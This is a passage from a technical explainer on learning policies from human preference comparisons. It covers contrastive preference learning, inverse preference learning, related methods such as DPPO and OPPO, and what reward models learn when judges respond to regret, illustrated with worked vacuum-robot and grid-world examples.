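With a limited dataset, more than one policy may minimise the loss. On square five in the staircase example, the vacuum drives down the stairs with probability 0.2, moves towards the dock with probability 0.5 and moves away with probability 0.3. If we halve the last two to 0.25 and 0.15, the probability of driving down the stairs rises to 0.6. Both segment probabilities also halve, to 0.1 and 0.03, so the loss becomes −log(0.1/0.13). This is still 0.26, even though the vacuum is now three times as likely to drive down the stairs.

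Hejna and colleagues give an example with one state and three actions, where judges have compared only the first two and chosen each equally often. Probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% minimise the loss, but so do 10%, 10% and 80%. If the judges had always chosen the first action, the loss would have no finite solution. It would keep falling as the second action's probability approached zero, which implies an infinitely negative advantage for that action.

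To show that the problem is general, they represent each comparison as a list with an entry for every state-action pair. The entry is γ^t if the pair appears at step t of the chosen segment, −γ^t if it appears at step t of the rejected one, and 0 if it appears in neither. The loss depends only on weighted sums of the policy's log-probabilities, one sum per comparison, with these entries as weights. There are usually far more state-action pairs than comparisons, so the policy can change in many ways without changing any of the sums, and actions missing from the data can receive any leftover probability.

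### Keeping the policy near the data

Their remedy is to multiply the rejected segment's score by a number λ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}(\lambda)} = -\sum \log \frac{e^{S_\theta(\sigma^+)}}{e^{S_\theta(\sigma^+)} + e^{\lambda S_\theta(\sigma^-)}}$$

With λ = 0.5, the rejected clip's probability enters the formula as its square root. For the original vacuum policy, the loss is −log(0.2/(0.2 + √0.06)) = 0.80. After the shift towards the stairs, it is −log(0.1/(0.1 + √0.03)) = 1.01. Lowering the probability of both clips now raises the loss, because the fall in the chosen clip's score counts in full and the fall in the rejected clip's score is halved.

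Hejna and colleagues prove a related result in Proposition 2. If two comparisons have the same plain loss under a given policy, the regularised loss is lower for the one whose segments are more probable under that policy. The result does not bound how badly the trained policy might perform.

The regulariser also distorts the fit slightly. Suppose a state has two actions and judges choose the first in 73% of one-step comparisons. At α = 1, the plain loss is lowest when the policy takes that action 73% of the time, which is correct. With λ = 0.5, the regularised loss is lowest at 75%. Theorem 1 therefore applies only to the plain loss.

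The other safeguard is to pretrain the policy by behaviour cloning, or training it to imitate the recorded actions. This only sets the policy's starting point, while λ affects every later update. Hejna and colleagues used all the segments in the comparison data for pretraining, including the rejected ones. In the experiments where the policy received the robot's state directly, pretraining took 200,000 of the 500,000 training steps. It improved performance on some tasks and reduced it on others, and they suspect it helps most where unfamiliar actions do the most harm.

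"Contrastive Preference Learning" also tests adding a cloning term to the loss, and a version that scores each action by how much more probable it is under the new policy than under a cloned reference policy. DPO is the special case of this second version in which segments are one step long and start from the same state.

### Contrastive losses and rankings

The "contrastive" in CPL refers to methods that train a model by comparing good examples with bad ones. Noise-contrastive estimation, which Gutmann and Hyvärinen introduced in 2010, trains a statistical model to distinguish real data from artificial noise. CPL's loss has the same form, with the chosen segment as the real example, the rejected segment as the noise, and the discounted sum of log-probabilities as the score.

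The loss extends to judges who rank several segments. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the judge picks the best segment, then the best of those left, and so on. Suppose a third vacuum clip has a segment probability of 0.04 and the judge ranks it last. At α = γ = 1, the loss is −log(0.2/0.3) for the first choice plus −log(0.06/0.1) for the second, or 0.92. With two segments, the formula reduces to the original loss. Each term has the form of InfoNCE, a standard loss for learning representations.

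Rankings can also provide many more pairs to learn from. A ranking of 20 segments contains 190 comparisons. When Hejna and colleagues trained on images with densely labelled data, they used every pair within a batch, which slightly improved results on some tasks. However, CPL has to process whole segments at once, so long segments use a lot of memory. A batch of 96 comparisons between 64-step segments contains 12,288 states.

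### Earlier methods based on distance

Hejna and colleagues adapted λ from direct preference-based policy optimisation (DPPO), a method that An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, had developed earlier the same year. DPPO also trains a policy to match preferred segments more closely than rejected ones, but it measures the match by distance instead of probability:

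$$d(\pi,\sigma) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \mathbb{E}_{\tilde a\sim\pi(\cdot|s_t)}\left[\|\tilde a - a_t\|\right]$$

This is the average distance between the actions the policy would take and the recorded ones. DPPO puts −d into the same logistic loss in place of S, and λ again reduces the weight of the rejected segment. An and colleagues chose the distance and the simple average for convenience, and did not derive the distance from a model of regret.

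In practice, the two losses can be close, but the squaring in CPL can matter. For a Gaussian policy with a fixed spread, log π is a negative squared distance plus a constant, so CPL sums squared distances, while DPPO averages unsquared ones. Suppose a judge always prefers a car to turn by 20° instead of 10° from the same position. CPL's loss without λ keeps falling as the policy's mean turn increases, without limit, because the squared distance to 10° grows faster than the squared distance to 20°. With λ = 0.5, the best mean turn is 30°, which is still larger than either turn the judge saw. For a DPPO policy that always makes the same turn, all turns of 20° or more have the same loss without λ. With any λ between 0 and 1, 20° is best.

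DPPO also trains a second network, a preference predictor, because An and colleagues assume a small set of labelled comparisons and a much larger collection of unlabelled behaviour. The predictor takes two whole segments and estimates which one a judge would prefer. The policy then learns from the predictor's labels on pairs from the larger collection. Early predictors often produced very different outputs for nearly identical segments, so the team added a penalty that pushes the prediction towards 50% when two segments overlap heavily.

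The predictor doesn't score individual actions, so it isn't a reward model in the usual sense, but like a reward model, it can label behaviour that no person has compared. Hejna and colleagues used the predictor when they tested CPL with only 100 or 500 human labels. A weakness of using it in DPPO is that the policy treats a 51% prediction exactly like a 99% one. An and colleagues also acknowledge that their method doesn't model errors in human labels.

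Offline preference-guided policy optimisation (OPPO), from *Beyond Reward* (Kang, Shi and colleagues, 2023), compares whole trajectories in a learned space. An encoder network turns each trajectory into a vector z, and a policy that takes both the state and z as input learns to reproduce the trajectory from its vector. At the same time, OPPO trains a single vector z* to represent ideal behaviour, with the loss

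$$\max\big(d(z^*, z^+) - d(z^*, z^-) + m,\; 0\big)$$

The vectors z⁺ and z⁻ belong to the preferred and rejected trajectories. The loss is zero once z* is closer to z⁺ than to z⁻ by at least the margin m. After training, the agent runs the policy with z* as its input.

Kang and colleagues relate this to regret because they assume that people compare each trajectory with an imagined optimal one. With computed labels on nine walking and running datasets, using z* gave a total normalised score of 718, compared with 582 when they used the vector of the best recorded trajectory. The preferences also help shape the encoder. When they switched off this effect on three of the datasets, the total fell from 200 to 184.

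One objection to reward models is that a single number per step can lose information, especially when an action's value depends on what happened earlier. This objection also applies to CPL, whose score is a sum with one term per step. CPL can't represent a preference for vacuuming the kitchen before the hall unless the state records which rooms are already clean. OPPO's vectors can represent the order of events, but its loss isn't the likelihood of a judge's choices, so Theorem 1 has no direct counterpart for OPPO.

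### A guarantee for limited data

CPL's theorem doesn't indicate how many comparisons would be enough. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a bound of this kind for a reward-model method called OPAC. In each round, OPAC searches for a reward function and a Q-function that fit the comparisons, roughly satisfy the Bellman equation and make the current policy look as bad as possible relative to the recorded actions. It then shifts the policy towards actions with higher Q-values. This pessimism keeps the policy from relying on high values that the data don't support. With enough rounds, and if the function classes are rich enough to contain the reward and Q-functions the proof needs, the leading part of the bound is

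$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; B\,H^2\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}$$

Here J is the ordinary expected return without an entropy bonus, n is the number of comparisons, and H is the number of steps in a trajectory. Each step has a reward between 0 and 1. The symbol ≲ omits constants and logarithmic factors. Halving the gap between the learned policy and the best one takes about four times as many comparisons.

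C measures coverage as the largest ratio, over all steps and state-action pairs, between how often the optimal policy takes an action in a state and how often the behaviour policy did. If the optimal policy takes a certain turn in half of its runs and the behaviour policy took it in 5%, C is at least 10. If the data never include that turn, C is infinite and the bound is useless. CPL's theorem avoids this by assuming comparisons of all possible behaviour, and λ is a practical substitute when that assumption fails.

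B depends on the preference model. Ren and Xie treat it as a constant, but under their definition it grows exponentially with H if the judge's log-odds equal the difference in return, from about 210 for 10-step trajectories to 31,000 for 20-step ones. When returns are far apart, the judge almost always makes the same choice, so the labels contain little information about the size of the difference. If the log-odds are instead the difference in return divided by H, B is only about 32 for 10 steps and 64 for 20.

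The bound assumes the partial return model, but in a deterministic environment the ordinary regret model would predict the same choices, because all the trajectories start in the same state and run to the end. The bound also doesn't show that OPAC needs fewer comparisons than CPL, because it applies only to OPAC and assumes an exact search over every candidate reward and Q-function, which neural network training can't guarantee.

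Ren and Xie also prove a lower bound on the number of trajectories any algorithm needs, with or without a reward model, when each trajectory comes with a noisy total score instead of a comparison. Getting within ε of the best return can take on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories, even with good coverage, two actions and a deterministic environment. The corresponding lower bound when every step has its own reward label is H³/ε². They attribute the extra factor of H to combining a whole trajectory's rewards into one label.

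## Theory: deriving inverse preference learning

CPL needs no reward function because it assumes that judges respond to regret. Inverse preference learning (IPL) keeps the older assumption that they respond to partial return. IPL's loss therefore needs a reward for every step of a segment, which it calculates from a Q-function.

### Running the Bellman equation backwards

Reinforcement learning normally starts with a reward and uses the Bellman equation to find the Q-values. Rearranging the equation gives the reward instead:

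$$r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[V(s')\right]$$

Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from the Q-value leaves only the reward for this step. Hejna and Sadigh call the result the implicit reward, and the rearranged formula is the inverse Bellman operator. With γ = 0.9, the vacuum's best value is −4.10 five squares from the dock and −3.44 four squares away. Moving towards the dock from five squares away has a Q-value of −4.10, so its implicit reward is −4.10 + 0.9 × 3.44, or −1, which is the correct reward.

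For a fixed policy, Q-functions and reward functions correspond one to one. Going from Q to the reward is simple arithmetic, since V is the policy's average Q-value in each state. In the other direction, Q is the expected discounted sum of rewards under the policy, and there is only one such sum. In matrix form,

$$r = (I - \gamma P^{\pi})\,Q, \qquad Q = (I + \gamma P^{\pi} + \gamma^2 (P^{\pi})^2 + \dots)\,r$$

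where P^π holds the probabilities of moving from each state-action pair to the next one. The series converges because γ is below 1.

The policy has to be fixed because it determines V. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and an action with a Q-value of 5 leads to a state where the two actions have Q-values of 4 and 0. If the policy always takes the better action, V is 4 and the implicit reward is 5 − 0.9 × 4 = 1.4. If it picks at random, V is 2 and the implicit reward is 5 − 0.9 × 2 = 3.2.

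This idea came from imitation learning, where the data are an expert's demonstrations instead of comparisons. Many earlier methods trained two networks against each other, a reward that scored the expert above the learner and a policy trained to raise the learner's score. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) replaced both with a single Q-function, which implies a reward through the formula above and a policy through the exponential rule of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. It also proved the one-to-one correspondence for values that include the entropy bonus. *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) describes ValueDICE, an imitation method from 2020, as already using an inverse Bellman operator. Hejna and Sadigh extended the proof to values without the entropy bonus and applied the idea to comparisons.

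### From Q-values to preferences

IPL puts the implicit reward into the partial return model:

$$P_Q(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{\sum_{\sigma_1} r_Q(s_t,a_t)}}{e^{\sum_{\sigma_1} r_Q(s_t,a_t)} + e^{\sum_{\sigma_2} r_Q(s_t,a_t)}}$$

Suppose two segments each last one step, with γ = 0.9. In the first, the action has a Q-value of 5 and leads to a state with a value of 4, so the implicit reward is 5 − 3.6 = 1.4. In the second, the Q-value is 4 and the next state's value is 5, so the implicit reward is 4 − 4.5 = −0.5. The difference is 1.9, so the model gives the first segment an 87% chance of being preferred. If a judge picks the second, training lowers the first Q-value and raises the second.

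IPL keeps the partial return model, so it still predicts that people are equally likely to prefer the clip of the vacuum approaching the dock or the clip of it retreating, even though its Q-function contains the information needed to tell the two apart.

### Which next value to subtract

A Q-function can fit the judge's choices perfectly and still rank the wrong action highest. Suppose one door gives a reward of 2 and ends the task. Another gives nothing at first but leads to a room where one action gives 10 and the other gives 0. The behaviour policy took the action that gives 10 only 10% of the time, so under that policy the room has a value of 1 and, with a discount factor of 0.9, the second door has a Q-value of 0.9. Under the optimal policy, the room has a value of 10 and the second door has a Q-value of 9.

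Both Q-functions imply the same rewards, since 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 and 9 − 0.9 × 10 are both zero. Under partial return, comparisons depend only on the rewards, so comparisons alone can't distinguish the two Q-functions, even though the first gives a higher value to the door worth 2 and the second to the room.

Hejna and Sadigh therefore subtract the value of the next state under the optimal policy. They estimate this value with an existing off-policy algorithm, which can learn from behaviour produced by a different policy. Some of these algorithms estimate the optimal value directly, while others alternate between estimating the current policy's value and improving the policy.

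### Why the implicit rewards need a penalty

Adding 3 to both implicit rewards in the example gives 4.4 and 2.5, and the predicted preference is still 87%. But the Q-values change much more than the rewards. In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to every Q-value. For c = 3, that is 30 at γ = 0.9 and 300 at γ = 0.99.

This causes trouble during training. Methods based on policy improvement raise the Q-values until they reach the optimum. If the implicit rewards can also rise without affecting the preference loss, the optimum keeps moving upwards and training may never reach it. IPL therefore adds a penalty on the squared implicit rewards:

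$$\mathcal{L}(Q) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log P_Q(\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[r_Q(s,a)^2\right]$$

Among pairs of rewards that differ by 1.9, the penalty is lowest for 0.95 and −0.95. The penalty also shrinks the difference between the rewards. If a judge always chose the first segment, the preference loss alone would push the two rewards apart forever. With λ = 0.5, the weight Hejna and Sadigh used for simulated walking, the rewards would settle at about 0.52 and −0.52, so the model would predict the judge's choice with a probability of only 74%.

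The penalty makes the solution unique, but it doesn't recover the constant that the comparisons left out. In the corridor, every move has a true reward of −1, so all clips with the same number of moves have equal partial returns. With balanced labels, IPL's penalty sets every implicit reward to zero, which makes driving to the dock no better than wandering.

A different penalty can give a different answer. *O-MAPL* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) extends the method to teams of agents, using another network to combine the agents' Q-values into one for the team. It maximises an objective that includes the term x − x²/2 for each implicit reward x. This term is largest at x = 1, so on the same corridor data it would give every move a reward of 1, and the vacuum would do best by never docking.

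Al-Hafez and colleagues discuss a related problem in imitation learning, where many methods assume the reward is zero after a task ends. If the learned rewards before that point are mostly positive, the agent benefits from delaying the end, and if they are mostly negative, it benefits from finishing early, whether or not the expert behaves that way.

The penalty's effect also depends on which actions it covers. Garg and colleagues derived their imitation method, IQ-Learn, with a penalty on the expert's actions only. This was unstable with continuous actions, so in practice they penalised the learner's actions too. Al-Hafez and colleagues prove that the wider penalty keeps the best implicit reward between −1/c and 1/c, where c is the penalty's weight. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) attributes IQ-Learn's heavy reliance on regularisation to an objective that can be far from smooth. IPL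 has a different objective, but it also performed much worse without the penalty in most of Hejna and Sadigh's tests.

### The full algorithm

IPL uses a set of comparisons and, optionally, a larger set of unlabelled transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed. The main versions train Q, V and the policy. Each training step draws a batch from both datasets and starts by updating Q to reduce the loss above, with V held fixed. Only the compared segments contribute to the preference part of the loss, but the penalty applies to both datasets.

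The next update fits V to the current Q-values. One version takes its loss from XQL, an offline algorithm that Garg, Hejna and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Extreme Q-Learning*:

$$\min_V\; \mathbb{E}\left[e^{z} - z - 1\right], \qquad z = \frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\alpha}$$

The exponential makes it costly for V to fall below a high Q-value, so V settles near the top of the range. Its exact minimum is

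$$V(s) = \alpha \log \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\left[e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}\right]$$

where μ is the behaviour policy. If the data contain two actions equally often, with Q-values of 5 and 4, then V is 4.62 at α = 1 and 4.93 at α = 0.1. A very large α would give the plain average of 4.5. This is the optimal value in a variant of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning that rewards the policy for staying close to μ instead of for staying random.

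The other version takes its value update from implicit Q-learning, the algorithm inside P-IQL, and Hejna and Sadigh used it for their main experiments because it allows a direct comparison with that baseline. It fits V with a lopsided squared error called an expectile loss, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) uses to give more weight to values above the estimate:

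$$\min_V\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|\tau - \mathbb{1}(Q < V)\right|\,(Q - V)^2\right]$$

The indicator 𝟙 is 1 if Q is below V and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5, V is the ordinary average of the Q-values. Hejna and Sadigh chose τ = 0.7, which penalizes V more for being below Q than for being above it and gives V = 4.7 in the same example.

Both updates use only actions that appear in the data, so an inflated Q-value for a missing action can't enter V.

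Finally, the algorithm extracts a policy by weighted regression:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\alpha}\,\log\pi(a|s)\right]$$

This is behaviour cloning with more weight on better actions. In the XQL example at α = 1, the two actions get weights of 1.46 and 0.54, so the policy takes the better one 73% of the time, up from 50% in the data. Training the policy doesn't affect Q or V in these two versions, so it could happen after they are learned. Hejna and Sadigh trained the policy alongside them to plot its progress.

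Inverse preference learning also has a smaller version with no value network, which estimates V(s) as the Q-value of the action that the current policy chooses. In this version, the policy does affect the implicit rewards, because changing its action in the next state changes the value that the formula subtracts.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Hejna and Sadigh prove that IPL converges to the optimal policy for r*, the reward function that minimises the penalised preference loss. The theorem assumes that the underlying algorithm would find the optimal policy if it had the reward, and that the penalty makes the loss strictly convex in the reward, so that r* is unique. The second assumption holds with a squared penalty and a separate reward for every state-action pair, because the problem is then ordinary regularised logistic regression.

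The argument is easiest to follow when V is a separate function. With V held fixed, choosing Q is the same as choosing the reward, so training Q until the loss stops falling must give

$$Q(s,a) = r^*(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[V(s')\right]$$

This is the update that a standard algorithm would make if r* were already known. Suppose r* is 1 for an action that always returns to the same state, with γ = 0.9 and V starting at 0. The first round gives a Q-value of 1. Setting V to 1 and fitting again gives 1.9, the next round gives 2.71, and the sequence approaches 10. Each round fits Q using the previous estimate, so IPL still bootstraps, although no network stores the reward.

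The theorem therefore shows that, in the setting of the proof, IPL reaches the same policy as a reward-model method with the same comparisons and penalty. It doesn't guarantee that r* is the judge's actual reward, because that also depends on the amount of data, the strength of the penalty and whether the judge follows partial return. CPL's theorem is stronger, showing that unlimited comparisons recover the judge's optimal policy, but it applies only to judges who follow regret.

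The practical algorithm also differs from the proof. r* is guaranteed to be unique only if the penalty covers every state and action, but the implementation applies it only to those in the data. In the proof, Q is fit completely before each change to V or the policy, whereas the algorithm takes one gradient step on Q, V and the policy in turn.

The implicit reward therefore changes whenever V does. In the first worked example, suppose the next value after the preferred action rises from 4 to 5 while the action's Q-value stays at 5. The action's implicit reward drops from 1.4 to 0.5, and the predicted preference falls from 87% to 73%, although the judge's answer hasn't changed. Training must raise the Q-value to restore the fit, which may raise V in earlier states and disturb other comparisons. In an offline reward-model method, the fitted reward stays fixed while the value estimates are updated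 to match it. Hejna and Sadigh call the changing reward a core limitation and suggest that it made training less stable on some datasets.

### One recorded outcome in place of an average

The implicit reward subtracts the average value of the possible next states, but a dataset usually records only one next state for each action, so IPL uses the value of that state instead. This makes no difference in a deterministic environment, but it can bias the Q-values in a stochastic one.

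Ordinary Q-learning can often avoid the bias. If V is fixed and the loss is the squared difference between Q and r + γV(s′), the best Q is the average of the targets, so randomness in the next state averages out over many samples. Garg et al. (2023) trained V separately from Q partly for this reason. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, shows that if V instead changes along with Q inside the square, the loss contains an extra term, γ² times the variance of the next state's value. Training then favours Q-functions that give the possible next states similar values, and more data doesn't remove this effect. Two independently sampled next states for the same state and action would solve the problem, but offline data rarely contain them.

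IPL holds V fixed during the Q update, so its squared penalty doesn't have this flaw. But the recorded outcome also enters the logistic formula, where errors in opposite directions don't cancel. Suppose a risky action has a true reward of 1 and leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or one worth 10. A judge who ignores which outcome occurred compares it with an action whose implicit reward is fixed at 0, and prefers the risky action 73% of the time.

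With γ = 0.9, the correct Q-value is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. But the value that minimises IPL's preference loss on single outcomes is about 8.85, regardless of the number of comparisons. At 5.5, the model would predict a preference of almost 100% after the bad outcome and 3% after the good one, and the average of the two is too low. If the next states were worth 4 and 6 instead, the loss would be minimised at 5.69, so the bias is small when the outcomes have similar values.

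A reward model that takes only the state and action as input avoids this bias, because no next value enters its preference loss. The convergence theorem also avoids it, by assuming the exact average. Hejna and Sadigh tested IPL in physics simulators that are close to deterministic, where the bias would hardly appear.

### How much of the pipeline IPL removes

IPL removes the reward network but still uses reinforcement learning. In Hejna and Sadigh's comparison, removing the reward network cut the parameter count for the standard networks by about 20%, from 348,000 to 279,000. Its learning rate, size and stopping point no longer need tuning, but IPL adds a penalty weight λ to tune, and the settings for the value update and policy extraction still need tuning.

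| | CPL | IPL |
|---|---|---|
| Preference model | Regret | Partial return |
| Networks learned | Policy | Q-function, value function and policy; one variant has no value network |
| Data used | States and actions in compared segments | Compared segments with their next states, plus unlabelled transitions if available |
| Can a reward be read out? | Only a reward that makes the learned policy optimal | Yes, an estimate of the reward in the partial return model |

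Hejna and colleagues point out that CPL needs no penalty against constant shifts, because its probabilities must add up to 1. But its loss does not directly use transitions that nobody has compared, whereas IPL uses them to learn which states lead to good outcomes.

The difference in the last row comes from what a policy can reveal. Kang sets out a classical result that, for known transition probabilities and a known discount factor, two rewards produce the same maximum-entropy policy exactly when they differ by

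$$\Phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\Phi(s')\right]$$

for some function Φ of the state. This is potential shaping. The reward α log π that CPL implies is one member of this family, and the learned policy can't show which member the judge had in mind.

Comparisons under partial return can distinguish many of these rewards. In a deterministic environment without discounting, shaping adds Φ(s₀) − Φ(sₙ) to a segment's partial return, so it changes the predicted choice between segments that start or end in different states. IPL's Q-function keeps that information, and a designer can calculate the implicit reward for any recorded transition to check what the system has learned. But if the judge was responding to regret, this implicit reward estimates something other than the judge's reward.

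## Theory and small simulations: what a reward model learns if judges follow regret

The partial return model makes an implausible prediction about the vacuum's two clips, yet engineers have used it to train many systems that work well. If people judge by regret, that success needs explaining. In their 2023 follow-up, Knox and colleagues examined what a reward-model method learns when it assumes partial return but the judges follow regret. They concluded that its "reward model" actually estimates the optimal advantage.

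### One formula for both models

Both preference models add up a number g for each step of a segment and put the totals into the same logistic formula. g is the reward r if judges follow partial return, and the optimal advantage A* if they follow regret. In both cases, training adjusts g until the predicted choices match the labels. With regret labels, g therefore approaches A*, even if the engineers call it a reward.

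The true reward of −1 per move can't produce the 98% preference for the approaching vacuum that regret predicts. But a reward model can assign any number to any move, so it fits the labels by giving 0 to each move towards the dock and −2 to each move away, or by using another pair of numbers that differ by 2. IPL uses the same formula, so its implicit reward would follow the same pattern, though its penalty would shrink the values.

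A reward-model agent treats the fitted function as a reward and uses reinforcement learning to maximise the total reward. A greedy agent skips reinforcement learning and takes the action with the highest estimated advantage in the current state. CPL resembles the greedy agent, but it represents the advantages as log-probabilities of a policy.

### The exact advantage as a reward

If the estimate is perfect, the reward-model agent has the same optimal policies as it would under the true reward. In the proof by Knox and colleagues, no sequence of actions can total more than zero, because the optimal advantage is never positive. Every state also has at least one action with an advantage of zero, so the agent can always achieve a total of zero. The best possible return from every state is therefore zero, and the Bellman equation reduces to

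$$Q^*_{\text{new}}(s,a) = A^*(s,a) + \gamma \cdot 0 = A^*(s,a)$$

The best actions under the new reward are then the ones with the highest advantage under the old one. (There is an exception without discounting. If wandering costs nothing, it also has an advantage of zero, so an agent could put off docking forever. A judge who discounts even slightly removes this problem.)

The discount factor no longer matters because it multiplies a value of zero. In the earlier choice between 3 now and 5 four moves later, a judge with γ = 0.9 values waiting at about 3.3, so the advantage is 0 for waiting and about −0.3 for taking the 3. An agent trained on those advantages will wait with any discount factor, even 0, because they already reflect the judge's discounting.

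Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, prove a related result that also covers suboptimal policies, which is useful because reinforcement learning often stops short of the best policy. If the discount factor stays the same, replacing the reward with the advantage shifts every policy's return from a given state by the same amount. From five squares away, the direct trip has a return of −5 under the true reward and 0 under the advantage, and a trip with one wrong turn has returns of −7 and −2. Both returns rise by 5, so the ranking stays the same.

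The advantage is also a strongly shaped reward, meaning that it includes long-run consequences in the reward for each move. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, suggested using the optimal value V* as the bonus in potential shaping. The shaped reward is then, on average,

$$r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[V^*(s')\right] - V^*(s) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) = A^*(s,a)$$

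The advantage is −1 − 4 + 5 = 0 when the vacuum approaches the dock and −1 − 6 + 5 = −2 when it retreats, so with the advantage as its reward, the vacuum can learn which move is better after a single move. The true reward is −1 for both moves, so with that reward it has to reach the dock before it can learn the difference.

Further reinforcement learning is therefore wasted effort. The greedy agent only has to compare the advantages of the available actions, while the reward-model agent uses computation, and often trial and error, to learn that every state has a value of zero. If the second agent learns offline, it also risks the bootstrapping errors described earlier. However, finding the highest advantage can be difficult when there are very many actions.

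Reinforcement learning can't correct a judge's false beliefs about the environment either. In an example from Marklund and Van Roy, a robot should reach a treasure quickly, and the judge wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right. The judge's regret labels favour moving left from the leftmost cell, so the trained robot pushes against the wall. It would discover that this wastes time if it were trained on the true reward, but when the reward is the advantage as the judge sees it, pushing against the wall earns zero, the highest reward available, however much experience the robot gets.

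### Faster learning in grid worlds

Knox and colleagues used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns Q-values by trial and error, to test the effect of shaping. In 100 grid worlds, they trained agents on the true reward, on the exact advantage and on an advantage estimated from 100,000 error-free computed labels. Agents learned fastest with the exact advantage and slowest with the true reward.

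The set-up may have favoured the advantage as a reward. The researchers tuned Q-learning on ten of the estimated advantage functions and started every Q-value at 0, which is already the correct value for a best action when the exact advantage is the reward. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) implies that training on the exact advantage with Q-values of 0 is like training on the true reward with each Q-value already set to the optimal value of its state. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that the benefit of shaping depends on the initial Q-values, which are hard to adjust in deep networks. The speed-up may therefore be smaller in deep networks.

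### When the best action does not score zero

Many errors in an estimated advantage affect both agents equally. If the highest estimate in every state is zero, the proof above still applies, and the reward-model agent has the same optimal policies as the greedy agent. Both may choose wrong actions, but treating the estimate as a reward adds no further mistakes.

Adding a constant to every step doesn't change the predictions for segments of equal length, so comparisons between them don't force the highest estimate to be zero. Suppose three-quarters of the vacuum's recorded moves are retreats, so the average advantage is −1.5. If an engineer shifts the learned rewards so they average zero, an approach gets 1.5 and a retreat gets −0.5. Moving away and back gives a total of 1, so an undiscounted reward-model agent will do this forever instead of docking. The greedy agent still drives straight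 to the dock, because 1.5 is higher than −0.5.

Christiano and colleagues shifted their rewards by a constant in this way, but the shift does no harm in tasks of fixed length. Knox and colleagues suggest that poor results in tasks of varying length may partly explain why researchers so often fix the length.

An error in the other direction makes an agent stop too soon. Suppose the vacuum should patrol forever, with a reward of 1 per move, and docking ends the patrol. With γ = 0.9, patrolling is worth 10. Docking gives 1 and then nothing, so its advantage is −9. If every advantage estimate is 0.5 too low, patrolling scores −0.5 per move and docking scores −9.5 once. An undiscounted agent will dock, because the total for patrolling falls without limit. With γ = 0.9, the total for patrolling forever is only −5, so the agent keeps patrolling. The discount factor therefore matters again once the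 estimates contain errors.

Knox and colleagues turned this reasoning into a rule about loops, which are segments that start and end in the same state. The rule uses the highest total estimated advantage of any loop to predict which agent will do better, if their performance differs. It assumes that actions have predictable outcomes and rewards are not discounted.

| Highest loop total | If the agent should finish the task | If the agent should carry on forever |
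|---|---|---|
| Positive | The reward-model agent never finishes, so the greedy agent does at least as well | The reward-model agent carries on and does at least as well as the greedy agent |
| Negative | The reward-model agent finishes and does at least as well as the greedy agent | The reward-model agent stops, so the greedy agent does at least as well |

They tested the rule on 90 small grid worlds of 3 to 10 cells. Finishing was best in 60 and carrying on forever in the other 30. The team varied the number of comparisons (10, 100 or 1,000), the segment length (one or two moves) and whether the computed labels contained errors, which gave 1,080 runs. The two agents performed differently in only 75 runs, and the rule correctly predicted the better one in 73. In the other two, both agents were near-optimal and their scores differed by less than 0.1, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour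 and 1 is optimal.

This is good evidence that a bias towards or against finishing causes the differences. However, the rule came from a detailed analysis of 90 small grid worlds, apparently the same ones it was tested on, so the test may not be independent. The rule also doesn't predict how often the agents will differ. To use it, a designer has to know whether the agent should finish, and nobody has worked out what makes the highest loop total positive or negative in a given run.

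The bias can also make a method look better than it is. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for reward and imitation learning, includes a pair of three-state tasks in which the agent can keep moving or end the episode early. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm that tends to stop early will do well in the −1 task and badly in the +1 task, whether or not it has learned anything about the goal. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) found a similar problem, in which an imitation learning algorithm with only negative rewards failed in environments with several ways to end an episode.

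### Clips that continue after the end

One remedy is to include the early-finishing clips described earlier, in which the docked vacuum sits in an absorbing state (one it can't leave) with a reward of zero. Suppose one two-step clip shows the vacuum docking and then sitting still, and another shows it making two good moves. Both have zero regret, so judges choose each equally often. If every good move, including docking, has the same estimated advantage c, the clips' totals are c and 2c, which are equal only if c = 0.

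In 30 grid worlds, adding such clips moved the highest estimate in each state closer to zero, though not all the way, especially in the larger datasets. According to the main text of Knox and colleagues' paper, the clips made a large difference to the reward-model agents but no noticeable difference to the greedy ones. The captions of two plots instead attribute the improvement to the greedy agents. The main text fits the theory better, because adding a constant can't change which action has the highest estimate.

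On the human labels from the 2022 study by Knox and colleagues, the partial return learner scored −12.7 without these clips and the regret learner scored 0.999, where 0 is random and 1 is optimal.

Another remedy is to subtract the highest estimate in each state from all the estimates there, so that the best action always gets zero. This removed every difference between the two agents in the 90 small grid worlds. But Knox and colleagues advise against it because the judges might follow partial return. In that case, the learned reward could correctly be −1 for every move, and the subtraction would turn it into 0 everywhere, so the reward would no longer favor docking the vacuum.

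### What a strong baseline can show about judges

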